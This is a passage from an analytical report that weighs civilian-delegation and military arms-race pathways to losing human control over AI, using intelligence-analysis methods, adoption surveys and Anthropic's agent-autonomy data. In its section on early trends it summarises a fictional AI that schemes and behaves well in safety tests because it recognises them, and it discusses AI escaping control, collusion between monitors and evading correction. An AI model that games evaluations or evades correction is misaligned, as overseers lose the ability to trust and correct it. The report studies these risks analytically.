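The most natural objection to the whole account is that commanders want weapons that work and obey orders. Scharre agrees that armed forces have strong reasons to want robust equipment, and that they often accept extra size and weight to get it.

But armed forces also tolerate accidents that would ruin most businesses. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in service. The V-22 crashed four times during development, killing 30 people, but the Pentagon continued the program. Obedience is not always a safeguard, since a perfectly obedient system in Petrov's place would have passed on the false warning of a missile attack.

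American policy now favours speed. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, described military AI as a race and told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. The department listed rules on testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, said it now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

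The strategy covers office software as well as battle planning, and it does not require anyone to remove human approval from lethal decisions. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that commanders will always put reliability first.

Slow procurement is a more persuasive objection. The Department of War strategy requires new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and rules out working with models that are "months or years old". This suggests that the forces had been well behind. Even in *AI 2027*, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026. Delay gives people time to find faults, but it offers little protection if the decisive step is a vote inside a company, or if the military abandons its usual procedures during a war.

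### Gradual loss of control inside armed forces

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, apply Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment to armed forces. They argue that when an AI system is faster and perhaps cheaper than one run by people, refusing it comes to look irresponsible to military leaders. As AI takes over more tasks, operations become too complex and opaque for people to oversee.

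Their example is an AI system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak. If a country comes to rely on this system alone, it may lose the range of experts it needs for reliable monitoring. The wholesaler's problem is the same, but here it affects security. Rivalry gives armed forces an extra reason to delegate to AI, but the damage comes from dependence, as it does in the civilian account.

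Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, because even an enemy's officers are safer than machines without compassion. They acknowledge several objections to arms control, including that openness can expose a country's weaknesses. Their case for gradual disempowerment includes no measurements. They say the idea still needs a clear definition, and that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

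### Smaller wars

Most versions of the military account are about the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could also contribute to loss of control. They propose three routes, each with a counterargument:

- War makes delay expensive, so armies deploy AI before they have made it safe. But this assumes that safety work makes AI slower or less capable, and leaders at war might become more cautious about weapons that could fail.
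- A long war leaves a fragile state short of capable officials, so it gives AI the information and authority they used to have. But AI might help the remaining officials instead of replacing them.
- Fighting makes it harder to notice a problem, trace it to AI and intervene, especially if nobody has safe access to the system or clear authority to shut it down. But satellite images and AI monitoring could make war zones easier to observe.

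Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control through military competition the "most speculative" of their three hypotheses. For the other two, on great-power war and terrorism, they broke the risk into factors and assessed each one. They chose not to do this for loss of control because the result would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. They are also unsure whether small wars add pressure beyond what ordinary competition over AI would create.

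All three routes require smaller states or armed groups to obtain very capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The count indicates how many places could be affected, but it doesn't measure how many have such AI. The route involving a shortage of officials also overlaps with the civilian account, since a wartime government might use AI to collect taxes as well as to operate artillery.

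### What to expect by 2026

If military competition is already leading to loss of control, three things should be visible by 2026.

| Expected by 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Armed forces remove human approval from lethal decisions, beyond the close defence against missiles that machines already handled | People still approve each attack, with enough time and information to refuse, and sometimes do |
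| Officials waive safety limits on military AI and give a rival's progress as the reason | Officials talk about rivals but keep the limits, or waive them for other reasons, such as cost |
| Military use runs ahead of commercial use: armed forces give new AI models more autonomy than companies do, and sooner | Companies go first, and armed forces follow with older models or stricter approval |

Confirming the prediction about safety limits requires evidence that someone skipped a test or lifted a restriction, not just a speech about China. The January 2026 strategy permits such exceptions and gives a reason for them, so the remaining evidence to look for is what the board has actually waived.

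If companies were ahead of militaries in deploying AI, that would be evidence against the claim that militaries have already delegated a lot to it. It would be only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which predicts slow procurement in 2026 and places the decisive events in 2027.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell when this account's predictions have failed. If no army reports a weapon that kills without human approval, there may be no such weapon, or an army may be keeping it secret. It would be better evidence against the account if armies under heavy pressure still kept people in charge of each attack in wars that outsiders can observe closely.

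## What each account predicts and how to weigh the evidence

The civilian and military accounts both predict that organisations will use more AI each year, supervise it less and trust it with more serious decisions, so evidence of these trends does little to show which account is right. The accounts differ on four questions.

| Question | Civilian-delegation pathway | Arms-race pathway |
|---|---|---|
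| Where does AI first gain autonomy over high-stakes decisions? | In lending, medicine, transport and public services | In targeting, air defence and command |
| What reason do people give for removing human checks? | Saving time and money, or keeping up with other companies | Keeping up with a rival state |
| Which sector leads? | Companies get the most capable AI first and allow it the most autonomy | Armed forces and intelligence services do |
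| Where is authority hardest to take back? | Where the people and skills to manage without AI have gone | Where an enemy could exploit a return to human approval |

### Where the predictions differ

Long before 2024, both sectors had machines that acted without human approval, such as trading algorithms and ships' missile defences. It is therefore fairer to compare the autonomy that each sector has granted since 2024, in decisions with similar stakes. The strongest evidence for the civilian account would be hospitals and banks letting AI make serious decisions alone while armies at war still required human approval for each attack.

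The reasons people give for removing human checks are easy to record but may be insincere. Intelligence analysts have long faced this problem. Heuer (1999), who wrote for the CIA's analysts, works through an example with invented evidence in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The question is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help answer it, because he might say one thing and do the other. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is evidence that Iraq would retaliate, because it would be more likely to send them if it was planning an attack.

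Claims about a race with China need the same caution. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the story of the flash war, is also the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy. It describes a camp that opposes any requirements on AI developers, arguing that rules would let China win. A company could make that argument against a rule when its real objection is the cost. Behaviour is better evidence of motive than speeches are. For example, if a defence ministry restored a human check once its rival had fallen behind, fear of the rival was probably the real reason for removing it.

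A lead in capability is weak evidence for either account, because companies can develop the best general models and sell them to both shops and armies. Even in *AI 2027*, the Pentagon adopts AI slowly. A lead in use is stronger evidence, especially if one sector lets the same model do more without approval than the other.

Authority is the hardest of these points to observe, because someone has to try to take it back. If the attempt fails, the reason determines which account it fits. An army that can't return to human approval because its enemy would shoot first fits the military account. If it can't return because it no longer trains people to do the work, that fits the civilian account, even though the organisation is military.

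### Diagnostic evidence and the likelihood ratio

Evidence is *diagnostic* if it helps people choose between explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* illustrates this with a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but not which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Growth in the use of AI likewise doesn't help us choose between the two accounts, because both predict it.

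The *likelihood ratio* measures how diagnostic an observation is. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't help in choosing between the two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for the ratio.

Suppose an analyst thinks the civilian and military accounts are equally likely and assumes that one of them is right. She then learns that more companies used AI this year than last. She would have given this a 90 per cent chance if the civilian account were right and an 80 per cent chance if the military one were. Imagine 200 worlds, 100 for each account. More companies use AI in 90 of the civilian worlds and 80 of the military ones. That leaves 170 worlds, of which 90 are civilian, so her confidence in the civilian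 account should rise from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

Suppose instead she learns that banks and hospitals have let AI make serious decisions alone, while armies at war still have humans approve every attack. She would have given this a probability of 0.6 on the civilian account and 0.2 on the military one. That leaves 60 civilian worlds and 20 military ones, so her confidence in the civilian account rises to 75 per cent. This news was less likely than the first on both accounts, but it changes her confidence much more because its likelihood ratio is 3, compared with about 1.1 for the growth in use.

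She can combine several observations by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the observations are independent of one another under each hypothesis. Suppose a newspaper, a consultancy and a think tank each report the trend in banks and armies, and she treats the reports as three separate observations. She multiplies 3 by 3 by 3, gets odds of 27 to 1, and becomes 96 per cent confident in the civilian account. If all three took the trend from the same survey, she has counted one observation three times, and her confidence should still be 75 per cent.

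These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but a rough range may be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can often put reasonable upper and lower limits on a likelihood ratio even when the hypotheses are vague. If the analyst can say only that the ratio is between 2 and 4, her confidence should rise from 50 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent.

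### Heuer's method and its limits

Heuer built a procedure around diagnostic evidence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe it as perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence analysis. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis. The analyst removes any evidence that fits them all equally well.

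The analyst then tries to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them, because one can easily list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable explanation. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and writes down which future events would change the assessment. The analyst must also consider what evidence is missing. If an enemy seems about to attack, for example, the preparations it hasn't made may be more revealing than those it has.

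There is little evidence that the method makes analysts more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation a puzzle about a captive who belonged to one of four invented tribes. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, how common each was in every tribe, and how large the tribes were. Half had a half-day of training in Heuer's method and instructions to use it.

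The training made analysts think more about which facts were diagnostic. Of the 25 trained analysts, 20 did this, compared with 8 of the 25 others. But only 3 of the trained analysts took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others whose answers the researchers could score. The experiment was small and its puzzle was much tidier than real intelligence work, but neglecting tribe sizes is a serious weakness, because a person with a trait typical of a tiny tribe may still be more likely to belong to a large one.

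The size of a tribe is an example of a *prior probability*, which is how likely a hypothesis was before the new evidence. Dhami and colleagues note that Heuer's method includes no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs, and can therefore produce a different result from the correct calculation when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. This probably applies to loss of control, because many people doubt that it will happen at all.

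### Rival hypotheses

The 75 per cent figure was based on the assumption that either the civilian or the military account was right. Heuer's method starts by listing all the reasonable alternatives, and there are several besides these two.

The civilian and military pathways may be a single process. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that humans could lose control if "militaries and companies grow so dependent on automation" that human authority loses its meaning. In their scenario, AI starts with emails and office administration and later runs departments and supply chains, until halting it would cut off people's livelihoods. Governments can't remove it from the armed forces either, because a force without it would be outmatched. People justify each step, even in the military, by the time or money it saves.

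If this account is right, autonomy should rise in companies and armed forces together. If one sector loosened its approval rules in the same years that the other tightened them, that would be evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this view when they list military rivalry as one of the reasons governments automate.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a looser version in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller problems. In his illustration, job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government reserves the best models for national security and for research inside AI companies. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage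 and is tempted to strike first.

That story begins with job losses and angry voters and ends with a likely war between states. Someone who studied only its early years might conclude that the civilian account fit better. Early evidence can therefore favour one account even when the other better describes how the process ends.

Overlap of this kind also complicates the comparison of likelihoods. *Probabilistic Models of Evidence*, an online guide from Skillful Reasoning, warns that such comparisons can go wrong unless the hypotheses exclude one another. As usually stated, the civilian and military accounts could both be true. Rewording them as claims about where humans *first* lose control of systems that matter helps, with the merged process as a separate hypothesis for cases in which neither sector comes first.

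Humans could instead first lose control inside an AI company, as they do in *AI 2027*. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how automated research could lead to this. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let such a process run at full speed.

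Fear of a rival could lead governments to accept a risk of 10 per cent or more, like the generals in the earlier example who feared losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said during the Manhattan Project that the acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

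The best evidence on this hypothesis would come from AI companies' own research, including incidents in which their systems escaped control. The number of loans that AI approves or drones that fire without permission hardly bears on this hypothesis, or on another route that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which one person deliberately releases a powerful agent without safeguards.

Finally, humans may keep control. Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. Delegation could rise under this hypothesis too, so the main difference from the civilian account is what happens after a failure. If humans keep control, they should be able to find the fault, correct it and take back authority if needed.

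### Evidence against both accounts

An observation can favour one hypothesis over another and still make both less likely. Skillful Reasoning gives the example of someone whose car keys are missing. She may have misplaced them, a relative may have borrowed them, or a thief may have taken them. She looks out of the window and sees her car. This favours the relative over the thief, because a thief would be more likely to have taken the car. But it makes both less likely than before, because the car would certainly be there if she had misplaced the keys.

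Similarly, suppose insurers let AI settle claims alone, a scandal follows, and they bring back human reviewers without much difficulty, while armies keep human approval throughout. The insurers' delegation fits the civilian account, but the easy reversal does not. The military account fares worse, because the armies did nothing it predicted. The analyst might start with a probability of 0.2 for each pathway and 0.6 for neither, which covers every other hypothesis, including that humans keep control. She multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum, 0.38.

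| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the observation | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-delegation pathway | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Arms-race pathway | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 79% |

The civilian pathway is now three times as likely as the military one, although its own probability has fallen from 20 to 16 per cent. If the analyst reported only how the two compare, she would again give the civilian account 75 per cent. Readers could easily take that as a warning about companies, even though the evidence should make them less worried about both pathways.

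### Military secrecy

Armies may keep quiet about autonomous weapons, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1998, American analysts reported no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, but India had concealed its preparations and carried out the tests that May. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts who see no evidence of something to ask why. It may not have happened, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked.

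A lack of reports is stronger evidence that something hasn't happened when outsiders would be more likely to find out about it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an army has secretly let its weapons attack without approval, and that outsiders would learn of it 40 per cent of the time. The chance of hearing nothing is then 60 per cent if the army has done it and close to 100 per cent if it hasn't, so hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 38 per cent. If the army is fighting a closely watched war, in which outsiders would find out 90 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent.

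Barak warns that failures have more opportunities to go unnoticed in closed settings, both in national security and in AI companies' internal use, than in a product with millions of users. A year without reported failures is therefore more reassuring about a public chatbot than about a classified system or an automated research laboratory.

### Adoption figures

Adoption figures are plentiful but weak evidence, and collecting more of them usually adds little. In the example above, growth in the use of AI had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. An analyst would need ten independent observations of that strength to shift her opinion as much as the single observation about banks and armies does. She is unlikely to find ten, because surveys of AI use tend to measure the same trend.

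Counting users may also mislead, because adoption can rise while the autonomy people give AI falls. A chatbot for a million defence staff would add far more users than an air-defence battery whose software fires by itself, but only the battery's software makes lethal decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe distinguishing AI that usefully assists people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research problem. They propose tracking AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security services, and measuring its share of the economy separately from labour and capital. These would be better measures of displacement than a count of users, although even a large role for AI could be harmless if people could still overrule it.

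### Early trends

Evidence about today's systems may reveal little about much stronger ones. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-2 mostly does what its makers want. Agent-3 is honest only about things that training can check, but it doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 does plot, but it behaves well in safety tests because it can recognise them: they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. Someone who judged later systems by Agent-2 would have been reassured just before the danger began. A good record up to 2026 could not rule out this pattern.

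Barak finds that future less likely. He thinks current models fail in ways connected to their assigned task, such as following an instruction literally while ignoring its purpose, and do not secretly pursue unrelated goals. He therefore thinks people can use one AI system to monitor another without worrying much that the two will conspire. He accepts that scheming might emerge as models improve, but expects warning signs. The disagreement is largely about whether people would see those signs in time.

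Dependence may also take longer than two or three years to develop. A hospital that gave its scheduling to AI in 2025 may still employ the people who did it in 2024, so it could probably take the work back in 2026 even if the civilian account is correct. Success should therefore count only slightly against that account, while failure would be much stronger evidence for it, because few people would expect a hospital to lose the ability so soon.

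Defenders of either account could misuse this point to dismiss every reassuring result as too early. Setting milestones in advance, as in Heuer's method, would partly prevent this. For example, someone who believes that dependence takes five years could predict that hospitals that hand their scheduling to AI in 2025 will, by 2030, be unable to manage a month without it. If those hospitals cope easily, that person should become less confident in the civilian account.

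## AI agents in companies: how common and how independent

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. The share saying yes was 3.7 per cent in September 2023, about 5 per cent in early 2024 and about 10 per cent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). It was 25 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the survey kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

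Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used AI to write advertisements but not to bake bread could fairly answer no. The Bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the same bakery should now answer yes. The next result was 17.3 per cent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the two versions by industry. The reported rate rose by 47 per cent in professional services but by 159 per cent in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line.

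Under the old question, adoption rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Under the new one, it rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, an increase of about two-fifths. The Bureau changed the wording again that October, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the answers. The first two results after the change, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, suggest that it made little difference.

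Large firms use AI the most. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, between 17 and 20 per cent of all firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By the end of that period, the share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, 32 per cent among those with 100 to 249, and below 20 per cent among those with four or fewer. It was 39.7 per cent in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. Willison calculated that, by early October, the average of the six latest surveys was 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.

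Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added questions about 15 functions. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. The imaginary wholesaler lost control of its operations by handing over ordering and delivery, which are among the functions where firms use AI least.

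Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people do their tasks. Of those that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. If companies had already delegated much of their work, AI should have been more common in core operations and replaced more tasks. This is modest evidence against the claim that the civilian process was well under way by early 2026. But only about one business in ten responded, and they answered the additional questions before most of that year's growth.

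### Why other surveys give higher figures

Several other surveys suggest that most companies use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function.

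Allen thinks such differences arise mainly from what each survey counts. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten employees each and one factory with 910. If only the factory uses AI, then 10 per cent of the town's firms use AI, but 91 per cent of its workers have an employer that does. In the United States, about 57 per cent of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 per cent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. The Census Bureau's usual figure counts every firm equally. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment instead, the share using AI rises from 18 to 32 per cent.

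Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the businesses in the Census survey said they did not know whether they used AI. Senior executives may be better informed, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Respondents may also report using AI even if they use it only a little. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

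According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in the records of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and it does not show how heavily businesses used what they bought.

| Share | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
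| 18% | US firms that used AI in any business function | December 2025 |
| 32% | The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 |
| 41% | US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 |
| 78% | US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 |
| 69% | Firms using AI in four countries, according to executives | Published February 2026 |
| Over 50% | Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | September 2026 |
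| Nearly 90% | McKinsey's respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 |

All these figures can be right at once, and none of them measures how much AI may do without a person's approval.

### Agents in large companies

Tinkoff and colleagues asked survey respondents about agents, which they describe as capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". In May and June 2026, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent. The 2026 survey had 595 respondents from large organisations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise.

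Scaling is the stage after experiments and pilots, but an organisation can reach it without using agents widely. A manufacturer with 50,000 employees counts as scaling even if only its IT department has rolled out an agent. No more than about 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

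Many AI agents in companies may not be very independent. In VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 71 per cent of enterprises said a quarter or fewer of the "agents" they had deployed could complete multi-step work on their own. Only 10 per cent said most of theirs could. TinyFish's *Adoption rate is a dashboard metric* cites a study of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of agents in regular use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

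Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at organisations outside the technology industry and found that agents generally worked within clear limits where mistakes would have serious consequences. At Duke Energy, an American electricity company, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica warns that most published accounts come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Both have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, and perhaps also to stress that people remain in charge.

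The companies that report the largest gains from AI also seem to pay more attention to human checks. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6 per cent of respondents who attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and describe the value they get from it as significant. In most functions, these respondents were more than three times as likely as others to say their organisation was scaling agents. They were also more likely to say it had decided when a person must check the output, which one would not expect if companies got ahead mainly by dropping human checks. But the group has only 92 people, all judging their own organisations, and a policy on when a person must check AI output may also let some of it go unchecked.

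The spread of agents in large companies, like other adoption figures, is only weak evidence for the civilian account over the military one. Showing that companies lead would require comparable figures from the armed forces, including figures for the agents that Pentagon staff now build themselves. Evidence that companies supervise agents less than the armed forces do, while giving them the same work, would support the civilian account more strongly.

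### How long agents work alone

Anthropic could look for such evidence in its own records instead of asking managers. Its February 2026 study, described earlier, used two sources. One was sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the company could follow from beginning to end. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude models. These calls covered many more kinds of work, but the company could examine each one only in isolation.

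In Claude Code, the researchers measured *turns*. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes as the most ambitious users let the agent work for longer.

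Turns lengthened smoothly, with no sharp jumps when Anthropic released a new model, so better models may not be the only explanation. The company suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The civilian account would predict this, although a longer turn may simply mean a larger task.

Anthropic's own employees provide a somewhat better comparison, because the group of users changed less. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They gave the agent more freedom, but they also had fewer mistakes to correct. Users who intervene less often have not lost control of the agent, provided that they would still notice if its work got worse.

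A follow-up in June 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using Claude to classify the sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

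A shop owner might tell Claude to find out why customers can't pay on her website and fix the problem. Claude would choose which files to read, what to change and which tests to run, and she would decide whether the result was satisfactory. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, she would keep the most important part of control, but she would lose it if she could no longer tell whether Claude had done what she asked.

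People who knew more about a task generally delegated more of it. The agent took about 12 actions on average after an instruction from an expert, compared with about five after one from a novice. Expertise here meant knowledge of the subject rather than of programming, so an accountant who had never written code could count as an expert when automating her accounts. This is reassuring for now, since the people who gave the agent the most work were also the best able to judge the result. Companies would lose that ability to judge the agent's work if employees stopped acquiring subject knowledge because they expected AI to do the work.

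The follow-up excluded sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. These sessions may be the least supervised. The finding that people make most planning decisions therefore applies only to sessions with a person present.

### Approval and interruption

In the February study, the most experienced users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users, which is the study's clearest sign of rising autonomy. Anthropic notes that some of this difference may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences, since Claude Code required approval for each action unless they changed the setting.

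Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw Claude, but had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. It therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action. The advice suits a company that sells agents, but the argument is reasonable, because a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands in a row may stop reading them.

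Anthropic mentions another explanation for the interruptions, which is that experienced users may have given Claude harder tasks. Such tasks need more correction however closely anyone is watching. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code before releasing it. A hospital manager can't test a decision to discharge a patient before carrying it out. Watching and stepping in may therefore work much less well outside software.

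The study also gives some support to the premise that human oversight decreases as agents do more. Of the tool calls that customers' agents made, 87 per cent of those for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for the most complex. A person can easily approve an edit to one line of code, but approving every step as an agent writes a large program would take all day. If companies give agents more complex work, the share of actions with a person involved will probably fall even if nobody relaxes the rules.

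Some oversight also depends on the agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently, and they would be a poor safeguard against an AI system trying to avoid correction.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks, instead of human approval of each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. This change fits the civilian prediction about granted autonomy better than any other evidence from Anthropic, because it applies to new and experienced users alike, whatever their task. Its practical effect was probably smaller than it looks, since many experienced users had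 already stopped approving each step, and anyone could choose a different setting.

### The stakes of what agents do

Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of tool calls had a human in the loop, but treats this figure as an upper limit. When its researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes wrongly classified calls as having one. For example, a conversation might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. At least 27 per cent of calls therefore seem to have had no human involved at that point, even if some customers checked the results later.

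The 0.8 per cent of calls that appeared irreversible amount to about 8,000 actions, but the share doesn't show how much harm each could do. To estimate the potential harm, the researchers had Claude score the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real work.

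Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. No other field, including finance, made up more than a few per cent. These figures probably exaggerate software's share, because the researchers sampled individual calls. An agent that edits 500 files is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that cancels a single customer's insurance, although the cancellation may matter more. Even so, if the civilian account is right, AI should spread from low-stakes to high-stakes work, and these data from late 2025 and early 2026 show little sign of that.

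The follow-up shows a small shift in that direction within Claude Code. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, including releasing and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. A faulty release reaches customers at once, unlike faulty code that is still on a programmer's computer. A company can therefore raise the stakes of an agent's work without moving into medicine or finance.

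### A fall in support for unreviewed changes

Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggest that some companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. The site asked whether respondents' organisations let agents make changes to live software after passing automated tests, without human review. In July, 75 per cent of those deploying autonomous agents either allowed this or were working towards it within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that the figure was 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

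The samples were small. In August, 140 people took part, and 16 per cent of them worked for organisations with no autonomous agents. That leaves about 118, so the difference between 56 and 75 per cent is about 22 people. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on 23 July, gives a figure of two-thirds across 157 enterprises, possibly lower than 75 per cent because it includes organisations without autonomous agents. If the August figure also included them, it would be 47 per cent, still a large fall from two-thirds.

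The increase in support for human approval is unlikely to be due to chance, since Plumb reports that it was statistically significant. A difference between the two groups of respondents is a more plausible explanation. Both groups were self-selected, and more of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI. Plumb shows that support also fell among these decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent, but they too were different people in each survey. In the same month, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools to evaluate agents rose from 31 to 59 per cent. Few companies change their software so quickly, so the August respondents may have come from rather different companies.

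If the fall is real, companies had good reason for caution. In August, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations tested AI before deployment said an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw in the past year. Plumb points out that the survey can't show whether these failures changed their minds.

The figures also combine what companies do with what they plan. Of the organisations with autonomous agents in August, 32 per cent already allowed unreviewed changes in low-risk cases, and 24 per cent were still working towards this. Dropping a plan to give agents authority is easier than taking back authority they already have. The fall is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that companies will allow agents more and more autonomy, and even weaker evidence about whether companies could reverse delegation once they depend on it.

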